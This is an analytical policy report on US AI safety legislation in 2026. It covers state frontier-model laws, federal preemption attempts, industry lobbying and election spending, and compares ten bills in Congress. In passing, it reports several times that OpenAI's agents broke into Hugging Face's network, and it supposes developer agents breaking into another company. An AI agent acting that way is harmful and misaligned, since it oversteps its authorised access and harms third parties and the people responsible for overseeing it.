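Opponents also worry that an exemption won't last. Once a state has an office that collects reports from five companies, lawmakers can bring in fifty more by lowering a threshold. California's Department of Technology can already recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. More companies can also cross the thresholds without any change in the law, as revenues grow and computing gets cheaper.

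This is a fair concern, though it applies to almost any law with a size limit. Raising the revenue threshold with inflation would help, as would requiring a full vote of the legislature to lower it. The department's updates may also favour small firms. If a university can one day afford 10^26 operations, it would be sensible to raise the compute threshold.

The opposite objection is that the thresholds miss companies they should catch. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that rules based on computing costs could flag harmless systems and overlook smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. A small team might train a model on biological data using far fewer than 10^26 operations, and that model might be more useful to someone making a pathogen than any chatbot. The team could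 also distil a large model into a smaller one. No state law of this kind would require the team to publish a plan in either case.

Revenue is an especially poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI started in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following year without selling a product. A company like that could train a leading model with no revenue. If it crossed California's computing threshold, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about its model, but it would not have to publish a safety plan.

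The EU partly addresses this problem by setting its computing threshold ten times lower and letting officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. This covers more of the danger, but a small company can't be sure it is exempt. Any version of these rules has to balance certainty for small firms against coverage of unusual risks.

### Washington's attempts to displace state law

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending law, which the House passed in May. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn then dropped the compromise and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted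 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

The vote count makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. But supporters had failed to find a version that could pass, even when it was attached to a bill their party badly wanted.

The White House then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Its July 2025 Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some money from states with "onerous" AI laws under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which helps states extend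 internet service. It targets the program's non-deployment funds, which don't pay for building networks.

A rural state counting on the money might drop an AI bill to be safe, especially since "onerous" is a matter of opinion. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the funding threat as a way to discourage states from legislating. But New York enacted the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

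On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace state laws the White House considered cumbersome. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflicted with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

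The administration has had one partial success, in Colorado. The privacy group complains that the state's new law removes many of the testing requirements in the old one. The Justice Department's lawsuit may have hurried the change, although Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the old law even when he signed it.

### One national rule, or none

Supporters of a single national rule have a good practical argument. Software crosses state lines, and a developer can't easily train one model for Illinois and another for Texas. Schruers says that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult. He says "the real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" and doesn't want preemption for its own sake.

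The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in an essay on the Commerce Clause that AI bills in California and New York may be unconstitutional because they impose costs on developers everywhere. The clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts sometimes strike down a state law whose burden on that trade far outweighs its local benefits. The firm would leave states to police harmful uses of AI within their own borders. But the constitutional argument could easily lose, because in 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

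So far the frontier laws conflict very little. A developer can meet the incident deadlines in both California and New York by reporting imminent dangers within 24 hours and everything else within 72. It can also publish one safety plan that meets all three states' requirements. Even if all 50 states each required a separate 333-hour report, the work would occupy about eight people full time and cost about $1.7 million at the lawyers' rate. That is about a third of 1 per cent of a $500 million budget, and in practice much of the text would be the same.

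The argument for one national standard is much stronger when applied to broad state laws on hiring, lending or chatbots. A ten-person company that sells a hiring tool in 20 states could face 20 sets of duties unless those states exempted companies below a revenue threshold.

Opponents of preemption mostly object to losing state laws before a national standard exists, not to the standard itself. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing an incident-reporting rule, and Congress wasn't offering a federal rule in its place. A developer whose agents broke into another company would still have faced general laws on hacking and negligence, but it would have had no AI-specific duty to report the incident to a government or to publish a safety plan beforehand.

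Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep control over issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He withdrew his AI safety bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back. He also opposes a three-year freeze on some state rules in a pending federal bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle any direct conflicts between state and federal law as they usually do, without a broad ban on state laws.

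CSIS adds that Congress can learn from state laws. By 2028, for example, Illinois should begin to find out whether compulsory audits catch problems that the companies missed. An earlier federal ban on such state laws would end the experiment before it produced any results.

### What developers and investors want

OpenAI's position has changed several times. In 2023 it openly supported licences for powerful models, according to CSIS. Axios (2025), after interviewing Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, reported that by March 2025 the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking confidently about growth and beating China. Andreessen Horowitz objected when California passed SB 53 that autumn. According to Wharton, Anthropic praised the law, while OpenAI and Meta saw good points in it but didn't explicitly endorse it.

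In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on 9 September 2026 for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. He also said OpenAI had supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, and he endorsed four more California bills. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Newsom signed two of the four the same day, on independent assessment and AI auditors.

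Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered some of these bills because AI capabilities had recently jumped. He now hopes states will copy one another's safeguards until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism". The administration, by contrast, sees state laws as an obstacle. Lehane's approach would suit a company that had little prospect of getting a federal law quickly and would prefer 50 similar state laws to 50 different ones.

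Critics close to the White House say that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The worked example suggests that the effect on rivals depends on whether the law exempts them. Lehane asked for rules that cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and exempt start-ups and small developers. Such a law would impose costs on OpenAI but not on its smaller rivals. The critics would have a much better case if a final bill dropped the exemption, or set requirements so expensive that no new company could afford to meet them as it grew.

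Lehane's two criteria can also conflict. He wants rules to be based on capabilities but to apply only to well-resourced laboratories. If a small company built a model that was very good at hacking, Congress would have to decide which criterion mattered more.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask for rules when it did. Its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A national standard might reassure investors and reduce the risk that another developer's accident would lead to harsher rules for everyone. These motives are a reason to read any eventual bill more carefully than the announcement.

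### Election spending

People in the AI industry funded campaigns on both sides of the dispute in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

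Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two of its races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats and would have won without help. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

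Much of the money was spent on one Democratic primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, ran for the House and lost. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Sledge's total from federal records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

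Leading the Future may have done itself serious harm in winning that victory. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of giving the group another $25 million, and its only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law, both won House seats with Public First's support.

Campaign money doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, but he then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician may have more to fear from voters than from the industry.

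Blocking legislation takes far fewer allies than passing it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". In January, Democrats will have neither those 60 votes nor the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026). State laws are also hard to displace, because a federal law overriding them would have to get through a Democratic House and a Senate where Democrats could easily block it.

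## How bills in Congress combine funding and rules

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In early December 2026, none of the main proposals on AI safety had passed. The table compares ten of them. A dash marks a missing detail, not zero.

| Bill | Money authorised | Duties on developers | State law | Sponsors | Status |
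|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million a year for CAISI, FY2027–32 | None | Left alone | Obernolte, Foushee, Babin, Mann, Franklin | Passed House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for CAISI, FY2027–29, plus fees | Safety plans, incident reports, audits twice a year | No state laws on developing AI models for three years | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
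| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | — | Safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits, emergency orders | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Obernolte, Trahan and four others at first | Introduced July 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | No sum for CAISI | None | Left alone | Young, Cantwell | Introduced 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | $10 million for CAISI, FY2027 only | No duty to share data; protection for whistleblowers | Left alone | Lieu | Introduced spring 2026 |
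| CREATE AI Act | — | None | Left alone | Obernolte, Beyer | A bill with the same aim passed House Science 29–0, June 2026 |
| EPIC Act | — | None | Left alone | — | Pending |
| SANDBOX Act | — | Waivers from federal rules, with incident reports | Left alone | Cruz | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | — | Compulsory federal testing before release | Left alone | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced September 2025 |
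| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | — | Ban, pause, and federal approval before release | — | Sanders, Casar | Introduced September 2026 |

The sums for CAISI range from $10 million for a single year to $100 million a year for three years. The CREATE AI Act would instead make the National AI Research Resource permanent, and the EPIC Act would create the NIST foundation that could accept private donations.

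### Funding with voluntary standards

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Babin. CAISI would keep testing models and helping write voluntary standards, and a future commerce secretary could not simply close it.

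The sponsors present the bill as a way to keep America ahead in developing and evaluating AI. In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, Babin said the package containing the bill would promote responsible innovation and strengthen national security. Members who oppose regulation can vote for more testing on these grounds.

On 25 June, the committee held its markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. According to the House Science Committee's list of amendments, members expanded CAISI's work in a voice vote. The additions came from three Democrats. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for AI agents, Foushee added research into how models reach their answers, and George Whitesides of California added the study of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

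The committee did not add any money. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" for the work it gave CAISI and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. He said the committee did not yet know the right number for either and should have a better idea of the cost by the time the bill reached the House floor. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans, perhaps including the Technology Modernization Fund loan.

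Obernolte withdrew the increase even though both party leaders on the committee seemed to want one. Lofgren said she would have supported it, according to FedScoop, and Babin said he favoured a higher figure. But Babin also wanted to authorise CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He didn't say what might undermine progress, but he may have expected a fivefold increase to lose the bill votes on the House floor or in the Senate.

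The committee approved the bill unanimously, which is good evidence that both parties want CAISI to exist. It is little evidence of how much they would spend on it, because nobody had to vote on the $100 million. Members avoided at least one other dispute that day, over a separate bill on data centres. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull that bill if she offered an amendment to it. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members shouldn't assume the committee would take up every amendment.

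The main objection to this design is that a company can refuse to be tested, or ignore what the testers find. Supporters of the design reply that companies share more with a tester that can't punish them. Two similar bills would put this arrangement into law. Under one of them, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), from the California Democrat Ted Lieu, no government could regulate a company using information the company had given CAISI, and CAISI couldn't require any company to share data.

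The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Todd Young and the Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell, goes further on secrecy. Only CAISI and the company itself could see material that the company had shared voluntarily and marked as confidential, though CAISI could publish combined results that didn't identify anyone. This promise persuades companies to share their results, but it could also keep those results from officials who need them. If a developer's confidential test records showed that its new model could disable a power grid, the bill as written would seem to bar CAISI from showing those records to the Department of Homeland Security, although CAISI could presumably still warn the department in general terms. Congress could fix this with an exception for serious threats.

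### Why CAISI would still need appropriators

H.R. 9363 would authorise $120 million for CAISI over six years, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9363*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. Even if Congress passed the bill, CAISI would get the $20 million a year only if appropriators later provided it.

Appropriators often provide much less than a law authorises. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in FY2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, a little under 60 per cent of that. At the same rate, CAISI would get less than $12 million of its $20 million.

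For FY2027, the bill's ceiling is also $7 million below the administration's request of $27 million. If H.R. 9363 were law, appropriators would have to exceed the authorised amount to grant the full request. House rules generally let a member object to spending that no law has authorised, although the majority usually waives that rule for spending bills. Congress could still give CAISI more than the authorised amount, but opponents of the increase could cite the lower ceiling as an argument against it.

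The bill's dates don't quite match either. It authorises money through FY2032, but according to PolicyRisk the section that creates CAISI expires five years after enactment. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, CAISI's legal basis would lapse in December 2031, more than nine months before the end of FY2032.

An authorisation would still be useful because it would establish that CAISI should exist, give appropriators an agreed figure to start from, and stop an administration from reorganising the office however it liked.

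The Great American AI Act draft would partly free CAISI from the appropriations process. CAISI could charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licensed, then spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. The fees couldn't exceed the cost of CAISI's work. The director would have to set them by regulation, with time for public comment, so they probably wouldn't bring in much in the first year.

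### Funding and duties in exchange for preemption

Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in early June. It would expand CAISI and impose new duties on developers, while limiting state law. People worried about AI risks would get funding and binding rules, and companies and supporters of light regulation would get one national standard.

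CAISI would receive up to $100 million a year for three years. It could pay technical staff as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. In return, it would have 27 sets of duties. Some, such as helping the Labor Department list jobs people should train for, have little to do with testing frontier models.

The heaviest duties would fall on developers above the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. Each would publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every six months. CAISI would license the auditors, who could see the developer's unredacted records. As in California, the developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. It could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

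The auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $1 billion, so the model would pass. If an auditor put the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can measure such a small probability well enough to settle which estimate is right. The test would also allow more risk from more useful models. Society treats cars and medicines this way, but it might be a poor rule for disasters that mostly hurt people who never used the product.

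In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate how people use a model after its release, and general laws, such as those on negligence, would still apply. State attorneys general could ask to see the companies' reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. The sponsors argue that model development needs uniform federal oversight because it matters to the national economy and to competition with other countries.

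The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over the preemption plan. One advocacy group called it "a generational mistake" to stop states from dealing with new harms, while some Republicans worried that the federal rules would hurt innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

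The timing strengthens the case against the deal. If Trump signed the draft on 1 January 2027, the ban on state laws would apparently begin at once. CAISI would have until the end of June to set up a system for incident reports, and developers would have until January 2028 to publish safety plans and hire auditors. The state ban and the main federal duties would all expire in January 2030, so states would lose their powers for three years while the safety plans and audits might be in force for only two.

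The money would be even less certain, because Congress would have to approve the $100 million every year, while the ban on state laws would remain in force without another vote. Congress could override California's and New York's laws and then leave CAISI with $10 million to license auditors, read their reports and carry out its other duties. Fees would reduce this risk, and a future draft could remove most of it by making the ban depend on CAISI receiving a minimum amount.

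The ban would also be broader than the federal duties, because it applies to developing any AI model, while the duties cover only frontier-model developers with revenue above certain thresholds. If a small company trained a dangerous model on biological data, a state couldn't require safety checks during training, and the new federal rules wouldn't either.

The sponsors can reply that a three-year limit would force Congress to return to the question soon, and that the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing. They also called the text a draft and changed it after hearing objections. In July they introduced part of it as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that he had supported the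 draft so the group could develop a better bill, and that the process had worked.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed the deal

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would narrow the ban on state laws. According to BillTrack50, it would leave states free to protect consumers and children, but override new state obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would probably still displace large parts of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover those subjects.

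The bill also changes which companies have duties, by counting what they spend on AI as well as what they earn. Over the previous three years, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Both must also have trained a model above the computing threshold. The table shows how the two texts would treat some invented companies that had done so:

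| Company | Draft of June | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million revenue last year, $700 million spent on AI in three years | large | not large |
| $20 million revenue in each of three years, $2 billion spent on AI | not covered | large |
| No revenue, $3 billion spent on AI | not covered | not large |

The FRONTIER Act is therefore better at covering a company that spends heavily before it has many customers. But a company with no revenue still avoids the main duties, however much it spends. Congress could fix this by applying those duties to any company that meets either threshold, instead of only those that meet both.

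Large developers would need an ordinary annual compliance audit, and only very large ones would need continuous assessment by a licensed auditor. The official who ran the system could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This addresses the worry that regulators will gradually extend the rules to smaller companies, but it could leave some dangerous models uncovered if they became much cheaper to train. In a Ripon Advance article, Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road".

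The bill would give the government a power it lacked in June, when Commerce used export controls to stop the release of two Anthropic models. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) states that an auditor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

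An emergency power to suspend models makes CAISI's budget more important, because the secretary would need technical advice to decide when to use it. A mistaken suspension could cost a developer a lot of money, and hesitation could let a disaster happen. But the FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security license auditors, a job the June draft gave to CAISI's director. Congress would need to keep the new office and CAISI from competing for the same small pool of money and experts.

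### Waivers from existing rules

Cruz's SANDBOX Act addresses the opposite concern, that existing rules stop people from using AI. It is named after regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under relaxed rules while officials watch. A company would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from a particular federal regulation. It would have to describe the benefits and explain how it would limit any danger to health, safety or consumers' finances.

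The agency that enforces the regulation would normally have 90 days to decide whether to grant a waiver. If it missed the deadline, it would be presumed to have agreed. If it refused, the company could appeal to the White House office. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. The company would have to report any serious harm within 72 hours.

Cruz argues that regulators wrote many rules before modern AI existed, so the rules can block useful products without making anyone safer. For example, federal rules require the driver of a broken-down lorry to put warning devices on the road, which a driverless lorry can't do. A company could ask to use flashing lights on the vehicle instead. If the lights worked, Congress or the agency could change the rule for everyone.

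Critics object that the public would become test subjects, and that a White House office could overrule the agency that knows the most about the danger. They also fear that a company with friends in the administration might get a waiver that its rival couldn't. That fear is more plausible after June 2026, when presidential advisers and business leaders reportedly influenced decisions about which models companies could release. Supporters reply that a waiver covers only the rules it names, that other laws still apply, and that regular reports would let Congress see which rules companies wanted to escape.

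The automatic approvals are the weakest part of the design. To judge an application in 90 days, an agency needs people who understand both AI and the rule. If it has only two such people and 40 applications arrive at once, some waivers will take effect because nobody had time to read the applications. Even this light-touch design therefore needs a well-staffed government. Congress could keep the waivers and drop the automatic approvals, or pay for the reviewers.

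The bill would do little for a developer that mainly wants to release a more powerful chatbot, because no federal rule requires permission to release one. The bill would matter more to companies that use AI in medicine, finance or transport.

### A pause until a new regulator exists

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the strictest of the ten. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until Congress sets up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department writes safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans before developing a model and would need final approval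 before releasing it to the public.

Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more powerful. Casar says no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. He adds that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

The strongest objection is that China could keep going during the pause. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors answer that the new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi. An international agreement is a reasonable goal, but the American pause would begin whether or not China had agreed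 to anything.

How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued one of its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law. If a Department of Artificial Intelligence took as long, the pause would last several times longer than America's lead over the best Chinese models, which testers estimated at four to eight months. Losing that time would be worth accepting if the alternative were a serious chance of catastrophe, as the sponsors believe.

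This design would give appropriators unusual power. A Congress that didn't want AI development to resume could refuse to fund the department, and the pause would continue. Supporters of light regulation might then have to argue for a bigger federal bureaucracy. A time limit on the pause would prevent this, but it would also let companies resume before anyone had written the rules.

The bill also leaves unclear which models it would cover. It would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Crowell & Moring add that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the capacity to break into secured systems and to speed up AI research. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face's network. Read broadly, the bill could ban models that companies already sell, even though none of them surpass people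 at every cognitive task.

Even some people who worry about superintelligence want a milder approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but didn't endorse the ban, saying "a more measured approach is necessary".

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put their most advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them. Developers that skipped the programme and released a system anyway could be fined at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department already has national laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts, so testing could begin much sooner than under a new department. The department would still need money to hire people who can test AI models.

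### The weeks before the new Congress

In November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, citing Obernolte, reported that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before Democrats took over on 3 January. According to the report, the bill would create CAISI within the Commerce Department and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

The reported $100 million for CAISI matches the Great American AI Act draft in amount and years. It doesn't match H.R. 9363, which authorises $20 million a year through 2032 and uses a different name for CAISI. The draft still had no bill number, and the House can't pass a discussion draft, so Obernolte's group would have to introduce it as a bill or add its funding to another one. The report is therefore weak evidence that the $100 million was close to passing.

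H.R. 9363 has the easiest path through the House, which can pass uncontroversial bills quickly with a two-thirds majority. The Senate can also move quickly, but only if no senator objects. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved an earlier bill by Obernolte to establish a similar centre, but it expired when that Congress ended a few months later.

The FRONTIER Act is further from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on the day Obernolte introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring report that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but its main Democratic author was already rewriting it.

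Trahan may go ahead with her new version without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to report more incidents, and to disclose and audit any use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

The change to preemption matters most. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, as in the June draft, the July bill would probably override New York's 72-hour deadline, but Trahan's new version would leave it in force. Companies would then have to follow the federal rule and keep track of any stricter state rules, so supporters of light regulation would lose much of what they were getting in exchange for the new duties. Trahan may be able to pass such a bill in the new House, but Republicans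 could still block it in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

States will probably keep adding to those rules in the meantime. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. That will increase the pressure for a single national standard, but it will also give more Democrats in Congress new laws from their own states to defend.

Some members are trying to keep the issue bipartisan. Whitesides and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, chair the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It began with more than two dozen members, around 6 per cent of the House, and plans to help write bills. A caucus can't approve a bill or set a budget, so its influence will depend on whether its members can persuade the committees.

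Democrats also hadn't decided which committees would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted a joint House and Senate committee, lost the party leadership vote to Schumer on 1 December. A special panel could hold hearings on both funding and rules, but it normally couldn't write CAISI's appropriation.

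Crowell & Moring list many other proposals that may return in the new Congress. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants NIST to write standards for the safe use of AI agents. Lieu wants companies to be able to shut down their systems, and he wants the secretary of homeland security to have the power to order a shutdown. Each proposal would give the government more technical work, so members who support them should also say how much more money NIST and the other agencies would need.

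### The midterms and public opinion

The best evidence that voters want Congress to act on AI comes from exit polls. In one, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll with a similar result, which is probably the same poll.

The question combined two subjects, and many people may have been thinking mainly about data centres. The 56 per cent would include people who voted because of rising electricity bills, fear of losing a job or worry about superintelligence, as well as those who wanted more AI investment and fewer rules. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Those results are clearer, but they are about where companies can build and how much power and water they can use, so they don't show what voters think about testing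 models.

The president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections, and voters had the economy and many other issues to consider, so the Democrats' large majorities don't show that voters chose the party for its AI policies either. The parties also didn't divide neatly over AI. Obernolte, a Republican, had proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, while Lieu's bill, introduced a few weeks before the June draft, would authorise only $10 million for a single year.

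None of these results measures support for spending more on AI safety. In a useful poll, pollsters would tell people that CAISI gets up to $10 million a year, ask whether it should get $84 million, and ask separately whether companies should have to submit their models for testing. Without such answers, newly elected members can fairly claim that many voters care about AI, but they can't claim a mandate for a particular budget or for any of the ten bills.
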